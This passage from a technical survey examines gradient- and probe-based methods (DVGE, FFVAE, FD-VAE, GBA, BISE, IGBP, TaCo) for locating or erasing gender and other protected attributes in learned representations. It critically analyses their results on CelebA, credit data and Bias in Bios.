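Exact ablation shows whether a dimension has the effect that its gradient predicts. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their gradient estimates, then test the highest-ranked ones directly. This removes false positives but can still miss components that were ranked too low. To check for these, they replace random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical limit on what they might have missed. Testing groups also helps when information is redundant. If a model uses z₁ + z₂ and both equal s, zeroing either one leaves every prediction unchanged, and only zeroing both shows that the model depends on them. Ablation cannot distinguish a suppressor from a dimension that holds the attribute, so it is best to compute the covariances as well.

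A random control tests whether the ranking finds better dimensions than chance. It deletes the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, repeats this many times, and compares the effects on the attribute and the main task with those of deleting the top-ranked dimensions. If gender is spread evenly over the code, the top-ranked dimensions will do no better than the random ones. The random dimensions should have values of similar size to the selected ones. Otherwise, a ranking by gradient × input could do better just because it picks dimensions with large values, whose deletion changes the code more.

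Training the probe several times shows whether the ranking is stable. Caraker and colleagues use at least five models and, for each pair of features, divide the average difference between their scores by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they treat the order as unresolved. Settling an order takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Δ is half of σ, that is 11 models. Changing only the random seed doesn't test stability for logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. It has a single best solution, so every seed leads to the same probe and the ranking looks perfectly stable. The researcher has to vary the training examples instead.

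## Perturbing a face model's latent code along its gender gradient

Zhang and colleagues use a probe's gradient to edit the latent codes of face images. Their method, DVGE (debiasing via gradient-based explanation), moves every dimension a little in whichever direction makes gender harder for the probe to predict, rather than ranking the dimensions and zeroing the top ones. It then trains the task model on the moved codes. They meant it to replace an older approach that tries to gather the protected attribute in a few dimensions and then deletes them.

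### Deleting dimensions

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, introduced a VAE with dimensions set aside for this purpose, the flexibly fair VAE (FFVAE). Its code has an ordinary part z and one extra dimension bⱼ for each protected attribute aⱼ. Training adds two terms to the usual VAE objective:

α log p(a | b) − γ KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ)).

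The α term rewards each bⱼ for predicting its own attribute. The γ term penalises statistical dependence between the set-aside dimensions and everything else. If both succeed, a user who wants predictions that don't depend on gender can drop the gender dimension or replace its value with noise. To protect a combination of two attributes, the user drops both of their dimensions. The encoder needs attribute labels during training but not afterwards.

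This worked well on synthetic images in which an object's shape correlated with its horizontal position. FFVAE removed nearly all of the demographic parity gap while losing little accuracy, whereas VAEs without set-aside dimensions couldn't reduce it by more than about 0.05. CelebA was harder. With heavy makeup as the task label, neither FFVAE nor a simpler VAE was consistently better, and for one subgroup no FFVAE setting produced a small gap. Creager and colleagues remark that research on disentanglement offers little guidance on correlated attributes.

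In CelebA, the label "Male" correlates strongly with other attributes. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found correlations of −0.667 with heavy makeup and −0.789 with lipstick. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing image representations, reports that 99.96% of the training images that show a mustache are labeled "Male".

A VAE can reduce its training penalty by mixing correlated attributes. Let s be gender and m makeup, both scaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of −0.667. If the code had one dimension for each, the dimensions would depend on each other, which the training penalises. But s + m and s − m are uncorrelated, so a code built from the sum and the difference can incur a smaller penalty. The difference has a correlation of 0.91 with gender, so a researcher would delete it to remove gender. The remaining sum has a correlation of 0.41 with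 gender and the same with makeup, so the deletion leaves some gender information behind and destroys most of the information about makeup.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained 4,260 models and found that existing methods fail to separate correlated factors. It also proved that a generative model cannot be disentangled if it fits such data as well as the true model does. This problem differs from the shortage of dimensions that Zhang and colleagues blame, and a longer code would not solve it. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) found that predictions from learned codes depended on a protected variable even though it was independent of the task label, with unfairness scores reaching 15 to 25% on five of seven datasets. Codes with higher disentanglement scores were mostly fairer, though.

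In *README*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020) measured what remains in FFVAE's code after deletion, using CelebA with "Male" as the protected attribute and "Attractive" as the task label. They also built an alternative, FD-VAE, which divides the code into three parts. Training encourages the task part to predict the task label and not gender, and the gender part to predict gender and not the task label. Information that predicts both doesn't fit in either part, so it can collect in the third, mutual part. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers trained on each part.

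| Part of the code | "Attractive" | "Male" |
|---|---|---|
| FFVAE, deleted half | 67.4 | 76.7 |
| FFVAE, kept half | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| FD-VAE, task part | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| FD-VAE, gender part | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| FD-VAE, mutual part | 67.2 | 68.9 |

Men appear in 38.7% of CelebA's test images, so always answering "not male" is correct 61.3% of the time. Predicting gender from the half of FFVAE's latent code that the user keeps still beats that by almost eight percentage points, and the discarded half predicts attractiveness better than the kept half does.

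FD-VAE drops the gender part, passes the mutual part through a layer trained to hide gender, and adds the result to the task part. Its equal opportunity gap was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for FFVAE, and its accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 62.7%. Without the extra layer, the gap was 19.8 points. A plain VAE had a gap of 27.2 points and an accuracy of 70.6%.

A smaller gap can also come from a worse classifier. For wavy hair, FD-VAE reduced the gap from the plain VAE's 47.1 points to 13.4, but mainly because it recognised wavy hair in only 17.2% of the women who had it, down from 52.7%. For men, the rate fell from 5.5% to 3.8%. FD-VAE's overall accuracy was 66.1%, less than three points better than always answering "no".

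### The DVGE procedure

DVGE leaves all dimensions in place. On CelebA it works as follows:

1. Train a VAE to compress each 64 × 64 image into a code of 10 numbers, then freeze it. This step needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues tried both FactorVAE, which encourages independent dimensions, and a plain VAE.
2. Train a probe d to predict the protected attribute from the code. The probe has five hidden layers of 1,000 units, so its gradient differs from face to face.
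3. Start training a task model g with the same architecture. For each face, compute the probe's gradient, which Zhang and colleagues call the "sensitive focus", and the task model's gradient.
4. Use both gradients to move the code from z to z′.
5. Update the task model on z′, and repeat steps 3 to 5 throughout its training.

The perturbation in step 4 is

z′ = z + Clip(η₁∇d(z) − η₂∇g(z)).

The constant η₁ sets the strength of the debiasing, and η₂ sets how strongly the perturbation supports the task. Clip limits the change in each dimension to 10% of that dimension's value, in either direction. After training, the task model receives the unperturbed codes. Switching to another protected attribute requires a new probe and a new task model, but the encoder stays the same.

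The signs in this formula look wrong at first. If d(z) were the probability of "male", adding its gradient would make every face look more male to the probe, including men's faces. If g(z) were the probability of "attractive", subtracting its gradient would push every face towards "not attractive". The formula makes sense only if the gradients are those of losses, and the paper does use them that way. Its rationale describes them as directions for optimising an objective, and an appendix explains that they come from a loss computed with each classifier's own prediction in place of the true label. Written out, the perturbation is

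z′ = z + Clip(η₁∇L(d(z), ŝ) − η₂∇L(g(z), ŷ)),

where ŝ and ŷ are the predicted gender and the predicted task label. Adding the first gradient raises the probe's loss and makes it less sure of the person's gender. Subtracting the second makes the task model surer of its current answer.

Take a face with three dimensions and a linear probe whose weights for "male" are 1.5, −0.5 and 2. Suppose the probe gives "male" a probability of 0.8. With the usual loss, −log P(male), the gradient is −(1 − 0.8) times the weights. Let the task model also be linear, with weights 0.5, −1 and 0 for "attractive" and a probability of 0.6, so its gradient is −0.4 times those weights. With η₁ = 1 and η₂ = 0.5, the code changes like this:

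| Dimension | Value | Probe's gradient | Task gradient | Change before clipping | Limit | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | ±0.15 | 1.35 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | ±0.20 | −2.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | ±0.01 | 0.09 |

The probability of "male" falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and the probability of "attractive" rises from 0.60 to 0.61. Without the clip, "male" would have fallen to 0.58. Most of the difference comes from dimension 3, which has the steepest gender gradient but a value so close to zero that the clip limits its change to 0.01.

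The size of the step also depends on how confident the probe is. If the probe had given "male" a probability of 0.99, its gradient would have been 20 times smaller. This is the saturation problem again, so the faces whose gender is easiest to predict tend to move least. Zhang and colleagues include the task term to protect accuracy, but because it uses predicted labels, the perturbation pushes the code further towards the wrong answer when the task model is wrong about a face.

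Training on perturbed codes may not make the model fairer on unperturbed ones. Suppose the perturbation only shrank a gender dimension from ±1 to ±0.9 for everyone. The task model could compensate with an 11% larger weight, as in the rescaling example, and would then respond more strongly to gender once the original values returned. The perturbation has to make the dimension less predictive of the task label, for instance by moving men and women with similar codes past each other. Whether it does so has to be tested.

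### Results on faces and credit applications

Zhang and colleagues compared DVGE with FFVAE, FD-VAE and adversarial training, which trains an encoder so that a second network fails to predict the protected attribute. They ran three experiments on CelebA and two on South German Credit, a table of 1,000 loan applicants. For each method, they tried many settings and plotted the ones that no other setting beat on both accuracy and fairness. The third column shows the demographic parity gap of a perfectly accurate classifier.

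| Protected attribute | Task label | Gap without mistakes | DVGE's accuracy at a given demographic parity gap | At a given equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Oval Face | 0.094 | Slightly above FFVAE and FD-VAE | Slightly above FFVAE and FD-VAE |
| Male | Attractive | 0.398 | Clearly highest | Clearly highest |
| Male and Young | Attractive | 0.445 | Highest overall, sometimes tied near zero | Highest overall, sometimes tied near zero |
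| Age | Credit risk | 0.188 | Far above FFVAE and adversarial training | Higher, but those two reach smaller gaps |
| Age and foreign worker | Credit risk | – | Highest by a large margin | Comparable |

The "Oval Face" experiment was meant to show that DVGE does no harm where there is hardly any unfairness to correct, but it is a weak test. Two annotators who labeled faces independently for *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* agreed on "oval face" about as often as chance would predict, so there may be little for any method to lose. Only 29.6% of the test faces carry the label, so a classifier that always predicts "no" would be 70.4% accurate and have no gap.

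The "Attractive" experiments were a harder test, and DVGE did best there. With "Male" as the protected attribute, it worked about as well with the plain VAE as with FactorVAE, which supports the argument that it doesn't need disentangled codes. But across all the experiments, the FactorVAE version was generally somewhat better.

A classifier must lose some accuracy in this task to close the demographic parity gap. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that 67.91% of the training images of women are labeled "Attractive", compared with 27.93% of those of men. The way to equalise the rates with the fewest errors is to classify 67.91% of men as attractive too, which contradicts the labels of 40% of the men. Men make up about 42% of the images, so a classifier without a gap cannot be more than about 83% accurate. Equal rates would also not remove a double standard in the labels. Park and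 He estimate that a woman's chance of being labeled attractive is 0.747 in a group of faces with youthful features and makeup, but 0.059 in a group with signs of ageing and facial hair. A man's chance is 0.284 in the first group and 0.099 in the second. Few women belong to the second group, but the demographic parity gap would not measure this difference even if many did.

On the credit data, DVGE's advantage depends on the fairness measure. When age was the protected attribute, FFVAE and adversarial training both reached smaller equal opportunity gaps than DVGE but were less accurate. FD-VAE was level with DVGE or slightly behind. For the combination of age and foreign-worker status, DVGE was clearly ahead on demographic parity but only comparable on equal opportunity. A lender who cares mainly about treating creditworthy applicants alike would have little reason to prefer DVGE. With only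 1,000 applicants, small differences could be noise.

The comparison may understate FD-VAE's performance. Park and colleagues gave it 60 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues gave it 10, with three for the task, four for mutual information and three for the protected attribute. They also kept FD-VAE's published hyperparameters but tuned those of FFVAE and DVGE.

### What a new probe can still read

To test whether the perturbation removes gender, Zhang and colleagues set η₂ to zero, perturbed the codes with increasing strength and trained new probes on the result. They also tested the original probe without retraining it. These are the accuracies for "Male" with the FactorVAE code:

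| Code | New probe | Original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Gender dimensions deleted | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| DVGE, η₁ = 0.2 | 0.735 | 0.726 |
| DVGE, η₁ = 0.6 | 0.661 | 0.557 |
| DVGE, η₁ = 1.0 | 0.648 | 0.458 |

At full strength, the original probe gets fewer than half of the faces right, but the new probe still gets 64.8% right. The result is similar for the plain VAE, where a new probe's score falls from 0.804 to 0.668, compared with 0.746 after deletion.

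If the scores are ordinary accuracies on CelebA's test images, always answering "not male" would score 0.613. A probe on the unchanged code beats this baseline by 18.5 points. Its advantage falls to 12.3 points after deletion and 3.5 after DVGE, so deletion removes a third of the advantage and DVGE removes about four fifths. If the scores instead gave men and women equal weight, the baseline would be 0.5, and DVGE would have removed only half of the advantage.

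The results for two attributes show this uncertainty more clearly. For "Male" and "Young" together, a new probe scored 0.752 on the unchanged FactorVAE code, 0.690 after deletion and 0.631 after DVGE at full strength. About 26.5% of the people in CelebA's training images are young men. If the probe was trained to distinguish them from everyone else, always answering "no" would score about 0.735, which is higher than the probe's score after either treatment. A competently trained probe should not do worse than a constant answer. If the probe instead had to name one of the four combinations, a constant answer would score at most about 0.51, well below 0.631. These numbers therefore don't establish how much information either method removed.

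The comparison with DVGE also used a weak form of deletion. The codes came from FactorVAE or the plain VAE, which, unlike FFVAE, don't learn to put gender in particular dimensions. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on the task part of FD-VAE's code predicted "Male" with an accuracy of 63.0%, slightly lower than the best DVGE result. The codes had different lengths, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a better deletion method might have matched DVGE on this test.

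### Whether the gradient covers every dimension

Zhang and colleagues argue that the probe learns to use every dimension of the code and all the gender information in it, including proxies such as beards, so its gradient should highlight this information wherever it is. In their causal diagram, deletion cuts the link between gender and the code but not the link between the proxies and the code, while DVGE cuts both.

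However, a probe trained in the ordinary way may not use all the gender information in a code, as the code that stored gender twice showed. The retrained probes suggest that something similar happens on real faces. Raising η₁ from 0.6 to 1.0 cut the original probe's accuracy by another 9.9 points, but a new probe's by only 1.3. The larger perturbations mostly affected the probe that had supplied the gradient and removed little information that a new probe could use.

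The causal diagram describes the codes during training. At inference, both links are intact, and the task model receives the unperturbed code, from which a probe can predict gender with about 0.8 accuracy. Any gain in fairness must come from what the task model has learned to ignore. The probe test can't measure this and leaves out the task term. When the task is predicting attractiveness, that term may strengthen features such as makeup, which are proxies for gender.

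DVGE still has an advantage over deletion that doesn't depend on covering everything. When gender lies along a diagonal, no single dimension is the right one to delete, but a small step along a good probe's gradient can change gender and little else. Clipping each dimension separately weakens this advantage because it changes the step's direction. In the three-dimensional example, combining the probe and the task model gave dimension 3 the largest change, but clipping made that change the smallest.

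DVGE's results therefore provide little evidence about where gender is stored. The method doesn't require identifying a gender dimension, and Zhang and colleagues don't report which of the ten dimensions had the steepest gradients. They also don't compare perturbations along the gradient with random perturbations of the same size.

No independent test of DVGE seems to have appeared. *CAD-VAE* (2025) returns to dividing the code, with a separate part for information that predicts both the task label and the protected attribute. It reports better accuracy and fairness than the methods it was compared with on the face datasets CelebA and UTKFace. *SwordBench* compares 16 ways of finding a direction for an attribute in the codes of larger image models, including CLIP and SigLIP. It found that a direction's accuracy in detecting an attribute poorly predicted the side effects of moving codes along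 that direction.

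## Masking image features and projecting text embeddings

DVGE moves every dimension of a code slightly along a probe's gradient. Other methods use the gradient to choose which features to set to zero, or to move a code all the way to the point where the probe gives "man" and "woman" equal probability.

Locating an attribute means identifying a fixed set of dimensions that hold it for every input and showing that the other dimensions hold little of it. Erasing it means changing the codes so that even a newly trained probe can't recover it. A method can succeed at one and fail at the other. If gender lies along a diagonal between two dimensions, removing the component along that diagonal erases gender, although neither dimension is specific to gender. If two dimensions each store gender, a researcher can correctly identify one and delete it, but gender remains fully readable from the other.

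### Masking features by the sign of the gradient

*Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning* (Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) aims to fix a side effect of adversarial training. Training a network to make a probe fail can harm its performance on the main task when the data are skewed. One of the paper's datasets, CIFAR-10S, has 50,000 small training images of ten kinds of object. In five of the classes, 95% of the images are in colour, and in the other five, 95% are greyscale. A probe can therefore use the object to predict whether an image is in colour, and the network can make the probe fail by making the objects harder to recognise.

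Their method, gradient based activations (GBA), adds a mask to adversarial training. For each image:

1. The probe predicts the attribute, and backpropagation gives the derivative of its highest output with respect to every feature.
2. If the prediction is correct, GBA zeroes the features with a positive derivative.
3. If the prediction is wrong, GBA zeroes the features with a negative derivative.
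4. The task classifier trains on what is left.

The reasoning is that a correct probe must have relied on features of the attribute, while a wrong one must have relied on features of the class, which the task classifier needs. Suppose an image has four features, the probe answers "woman", and the derivatives of this output are 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.6. The method masks features 1 and 3 if the person is a woman, and features 2 and 4 if the person is a man. Only the sign of a derivative matters, so 0.1 counts as much as 0.8.

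When an attribute has two values and whatever raises one of the probe's outputs lowers the other, the rule zeroes the features that push the probe towards the person's true gender, whether or not the probe was right. With a linear probe, all women get one mask and all men get the opposite one, so the pattern of zeros can itself reveal gender. GBA doesn't locate gender in this case, because it zeroes each of the probe's features for only one gender. Masking images after training would also require knowing each person's gender.

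The table shows GBA's results on CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute. It separates images that follow the correlation in the data, such as women with heavy makeup and men without, from images that go against it. The last column is the difference in accuracy between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Task and training | Accuracy when following the correlation (%) | Accuracy when going against it (%) | Gap |
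|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup, ordinary | 92.4 | 31.5 | 61.0 |
| Heavy makeup, adversarial | 92.1 | 33.8 | 58.3 |
| Heavy makeup, adversarial with GBA | 81.5 | 49.8 | 31.7 |
| Hair colour, ordinary | 90.6 | 57.4 | 33.2 |
| Hair colour, adversarial | 93.4 | 62.8 | 30.7 |
| Hair colour, adversarial with GBA | 90.7 | 83.3 | 7.4 |

The hair colour result is impressive because accuracy on the images that go against the correlation rises by 26 points over ordinary training, without falling on the others. For makeup, GBA halves the gap between the two groups, but partly because accuracy falls by 11 points on the images that follow the correlation. Accuracy on the images that go against it is still no better than chance.

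On CIFAR-10S, adversarial training alone nearly closed the gap but lowered average accuracy from 88.4% to 86.8%. With GBA, accuracy was 92.0% and the gap was 0.1 points. A simpler network with separate classifiers for colour and greyscale images did about as well, at 92.1% and 0.5 points, and matched GBA's gap on hair colour. GBA did slightly worse than another method on handwritten digits in ten colours when 98% of the training images followed the correlation.

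Kurmi and colleagues also tried two simpler rules on CIFAR-10S. Always zeroing the features with a positive derivative gave an accuracy of 91.3% and a gap of 1.5 points. Zeroing them only when the probe was right gave 90.4% and 0.6 points. All the masks achieved most of the gain over plain adversarial training. The comparison did not include random masks of the same size, so some of the gain may come simply from dropping features, which is a common way to improve a network's generalisation.

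The evidence that the features no longer contain colour is also weak. After training with GBA, the probe was wrong about nearly all images in which the object did not have its usual colour. This shows that the probe was predicting each object's usual colour, but a probe trained on balanced images might still have detected the actual colour.

### One mask for every image

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, ran this kind of test on their own method, BISE (bias-invariant subnetwork extraction). BISE freezes the weights of an ordinarily trained network and learns which neurons or filters to remove. A filter is a unit that responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image. The resulting mask is the same for every image, unlike GBA's masks.

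Each filter gets a number mᵢ that starts at zero, and BISE removes the filter if mᵢ becomes negative. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + γ × (information about the attribute that an auxiliary probe extracts).

The task loss gives extra weight to rare combinations, such as blond men. The auxiliary probe takes the network's final representation as input and keeps training alongside the mask so it can adapt as the mask removes filters.

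The mask is closely related to a gradient score. Switching a filter on or off is a step function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so BISE substitutes a nonzero derivative in the backward pass. The first update to mᵢ is then proportional to the negative of the filter's gradient × input for the combined loss, so mᵢ falls for filters whose removal should lower that loss. An ordinary saliency ranking uses only these first gradients, but BISE recalculates them after every update, so the final mask reflects which filters have already been removed.

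On CelebA, with hair colour as the task and gender as the protected attribute, BISE raised accuracy on an unbiased test set from 76.5% to 89.7%. It removed about two thirds of the network's parameters and left the rest unchanged. Training the smaller network further raised accuracy to 91.8%.

De Moura Matos and colleagues examined the method more closely on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where 99% of the training images of each digit had the same colour. The original network was 88.9% accurate on images whose colours were unrelated to the digit. Removing filters in order of mᵢ improved this accuracy, whereas removing random filters quickly reduced it and removing the filters with the smallest weights never improved it.

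It is mostly not finding the filters that hold colour, though. The next table shows what each part of the loss contributed.

| Extra weight for rare combinations | Auxiliary probe | Accuracy (%) | Parameters removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9 | 5.8 |
| Yes | No | 96.0 | 18.5 |
| No | Yes | 91.1 | 18.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1 | 20.9 |

The auxiliary probe is the only part of the loss that tests for colour directly, but it added almost nothing to the accuracy. Of the 7.2 points gained over the original network, 3.0 came from learning a mask with the ordinary task loss alone and about four from reweighting the examples. The values of mᵢ therefore mainly reflect whether a filter helps the task, especially when colour is a poor guide.

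The test with a new probe fits this reading. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained colour classifiers on the codes of the original and the pruned network, using images in which colour and digit were unrelated. Accuracy was 97.6% for the original network and 82.1% for the pruned one, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of the information about colour survived pruning, but the network's digit predictions depended on it much less. BISE does identify dimensions, as a fixed, ranked list of filters. Removing them reduces the network's reliance on the attribute, but the attribute can still be read from the filters that remain.

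A mask can only keep what the network has learned. When 99.9% of the training digits had their usual colour, the original network was 10.0% accurate on the unbiased test set, the same as guessing. The best mask raised this to just 15.7%.

### Moving an embedding to the probe's decision surface

Researchers working with text often use embeddings, which are fixed vectors that a language model has computed for words or documents. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) edits embeddings by iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), which moves each one to the surface where a non-linear probe gives both genders a probability of 0.5.

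Let f(x) be the probe's output before the sigmoid, so that f(x) = 0 on this surface. The aim is to find the shortest step δ for which f(x + δ) = 0. Replacing f by its first-order approximation gives

f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ = 0.

Many steps satisfy this equation, and the shortest one points along the gradient:

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

Iskander and colleagues derive the same formula from a new loss, ½(log p − log(1 − p))², where p is the probability that the probe gives to the true gender. This loss equals ½f(x)², so its gradient is f(x)∇f(x). The usual cross-entropy loss multiplies ∇f(x) by only 1 − p. If the probe is 99% sure and correct, that factor is 0.01, compared with 4.6 for the new loss. IGBP avoids the saturation that leaves the most recognisable faces almost unmoved in DVGE. It also doesn't require the person's gender label, since f(x) and its gradient come from the probe alone.

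A probe might compute f(x) = 2·max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − 3, where positive values mean "woman". For a woman whose code is (2, 1), f is 2, so the probe's probability for "woman" is 0.88. The gradient is (2, 1) and its squared length is 5, so the step subtracts 2/5 of the gradient. The new code is (1.2, 0.6), where f is exactly 0.

For a woman at (3, 0.5), f is 3.5 and the step leads to (1.6, −0.2). On the way, x₂ falls below zero and the second term stops changing, which the gradient at the starting point does not reflect. As a result, f is 0.2 instead of 0, and the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.55. In general, the step is exact only if the probe is linear between the old code and the new one. IGBP's probes consist of many linear pieces because their hidden neurons use the same max function.

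If the whole probe is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the step deletes the same direction from every code and IGBP is identical to INLP. Kumar and colleagues proved that INLP's repeated deletions shrink the codes, potentially to zero. With a non-linear probe, the deleted direction differs from person to person, and Iskander and colleagues argue that this preserves more of the other information.

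One step defeats only the probe that supplied the gradient. In the code that stores gender twice, a step guided by the probe 2z₁ sets z₁ to zero for everyone but leaves z₂ unchanged. A second step, guided by a new probe, sets z₂ to zero as well. If the first probe had been z₁ + z₂, one step would have been enough. IGBP therefore trains a new probe after each round. To edit a new person's code, it applies all the saved probes in order, which is slower than a single projection.

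More rounds don't help if the probe relies on the wrong feature. In the example with four people, a large-margin probe gives equal weight to gender and profession. One step moves the women from (1, 1) and (3, −1) to (0, 0) and (2, −2), and the men from (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) to (0, 0) and (−2, 2). The profession feature, the second coordinate, averaged zero for both groups before the step. It now averages −1 for women and 1 for men, so the edit has made profession a proxy for gender.

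A step can also produce a code that no real text would have. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which nearby unedited codes vary, and limits each step to a fraction of the distance to those codes. Applying it after INLP, LEACE (another linear method) or IGBP removed more of the attribute with little additional damage to other information.

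### What IGBP leaves behind

Iskander and colleagues tested the method for gender on Bias in Bios and for race on tweets. The race labels record whether a tweet is in African American English or Standard American English, so the method erased dialect, a proxy for race. The table compares IGBP with INLP and RLACE. Like INLP, RLACE deletes linear directions, but it finds them through adversarial training against a probe. The true positive gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier correctly recognises examples of a label, combined over all labels as a root mean square. It extends the equal opportunity gap to more than one label. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

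| Codes and edit | Task accuracy | True positive gap | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (BERT), none | 79.9 | 15.6 | 99.3 |
| Biographies (BERT), INLP | 75.7 | 13.5 | 95.8 |
| Biographies (BERT), RLACE | 79.8 | 13.5 | 98.6 |
| Biographies (BERT), IGBP | 78.8 | 9.9 | 69.7 |
| Tweets, none | 73.9 | 30.2 | 75.7 |
| Tweets, INLP | 69.6 | 17.6 | 62.3 |
| Tweets, RLACE | 73.0 | 13.5 | 61.9 |
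| Tweets, IGBP | 72.9 | 9.2 | 56.5 |

The new probe had two hidden layers, one more than the probes that guided the edits, so this is a fair test of erasure. IGBP did far better than the linear methods on the biographies, where the new probe could still predict gender almost perfectly after INLP and RLACE, but its advantage was smaller on the tweets. The results were similar for a second language model, RoBERTa, and for versions of both models trained further on the occupation task. With these further-trained versions, the new probe's accuracy after IGBP was about 66%.

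*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) reports that occupation alone predicts gender in Bias in Bios with 62% accuracy. Gender accuracy therefore can't fall below 62% for a code that preserves occupation perfectly, which makes the figures above look even better. The difference between about 66% and 62% may come from the different versions of the dataset, though the 69.7% for ordinary BERT codes suggests that some further information about gender remains.

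IGBP's stopping rule does not take this target into account. It ends the procedure when a new probe's accuracy is within two points of that from always guessing the larger group, or when task accuracy on the development data drops below 98% of its original value. Meeting the first condition on the biographies would destroy information about occupation. RoBERTa's final accuracy on the test data was 98.0% of the original, so the second condition probably ended at least one of the runs. The amount of gender information left in the codes therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up.

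An experiment on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, shows that a linear edit may erase little of the information about a protected attribute. Iskander and colleagues labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the line from "she" to "he". After INLP, a linear classifier recovered the labels with only 55% accuracy, but a non-linear one still reached 94%. IGBP reduced the non-linear classifier's accuracy to 70%. So even when a single direction defines the labels, a classifier can recover them from the rest of the vector.

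IGBP erases gender information without identifying which dimensions hold it, because it may change every dimension, in a direction that differs for each person and each round. Even with linear erasers, the number of directions removed is a poor guide to how many hold the attribute. INLP may need to remove hundreds, while mean projection, one of the procedures tested in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removes only one per attribute value.

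### Ranking components with TaCo

TaCo (targeted concept erasure) does produce a ranked list. Jourdan and colleagues start with a matrix A that contains the final codes of all the biographies, and approximate it as

A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a direction in the original space, and the corresponding column of U contains the strength of that direction in each biography. Jourdan and colleagues replace the 512 or 768 original dimensions with 20 of these components, which they call concepts. They tried three decompositions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA) are used to find the directions that account for most of the variation, and independent component analysis is used to find statistically independent ones.

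They then score each component for its importance to a gender classifier and, separately, to an occupation classifier. The score is not a gradient. It measures variance, using what statisticians call the total Sobol index. The procedure multiplies every component by its own random number between 0 and 1, runs the classifier and records how much the output varies. For component i, with random multiplier Mᵢ and output Y, the index is

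Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other multiplier were fixed. It includes effects that the component has only in combination with others, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

For a linear classifier, this gives almost the same ranking as a gradient score. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 1 to the output for some person. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the components cause variances of 9/12 and 1/12, and their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. These indices are the squared values of gradient × input, scaled to add up to 1.

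The scores differ when the classifier is non-linear. The random multipliers cover the whole range between zero and a component's actual value, so a component can't score low just because the output is flat near that value. The index still depends on how one trained classifier uses the code, so a component that only cancels noise can get a high score, as it can with a gradient.

TaCo deletes the components with the highest ratio of gender importance to occupation importance, then trains a new occupation classifier. To see what a component represents, Jourdan and colleagues remove words from a biography one at a time and observe the effect. The table shows three SVD components of RoBERTa's codes.

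| Component | Importance to gender | Importance to occupation | Ratio | Related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 5% | 6.4 | Pronouns such as "he" and "she" |
| 8 | 16% | 12% | 1.3 | Occupations with a gender imbalance, such as dietitian and software engineer |
| 19 | 12% | 33% | 0.4 | Terms related to professors |

Component 1 is a good candidate for deletion because it strongly affects gender predictions but barely affects occupation predictions. Component 8 is a proxy, and deleting it would remove information about occupation. Component 19 has some influence on the gender classifier, but a researcher would delete it late because occupation predictions depend heavily on it. Stopping after the first few deletions therefore leaves in place components that the gender classifier used.

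Jourdan and colleagues argue that no model could recover the deleted information, because TaCo removes it instead of hiding it from linear probes. This is true only if the remaining components don't duplicate that information. They acknowledge that a component may mix gender and occupation. Removing pronouns from the text has the same limitation. A RoBERTa model trained to predict gender from the biographies was 99% accurate, and still 90% accurate after they neutralised first names, pronouns and other explicit indicators.

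They tested TaCo by training a new two-layer classifier on the edited codes of four language models. The classifier recovered considerably less gender after TaCo with PCA or SVD than after INLP, RLACE or LEACE, with a small loss of occupation accuracy. The paper plots these results as curves against the 62% floor but doesn't list the accuracies, so they can't be compared precisely with IGBP's. INLP, RLACE and LEACE were designed to defeat linear probes, so they were easy to beat in a non-linear test.

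The comparison also doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. Reducing a code to 20 components already discards information, and every TaCo result includes at least one deletion as well. A run that kept all 20 components would have separated the two effects, and a run that deleted random components would have shown whether selecting them by Sobol index was better than selecting them at random.

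Of the four methods, TaCo comes closest to locating gender. Its components are the same for every biography, and each has a gender score and, with SVD, a set of recognisable words. But a component is a direction that may involve all of the original dimensions, so TaCo doesn't identify individual neurons. PCA removed slightly more gender information than SVD but didn't locate it more clearly, since the words related to PCA's components formed no coherent pattern.

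### Erasing without a ranking

Later erasure methods mostly do not score individual dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the distribution of women's codes match that of men's. The user chooses how many directions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more gender information but also more of all other information. The deleted directions form a fixed subspace, so the method locates gender in a sense, but it does not give each direction in that subspace a gender score.

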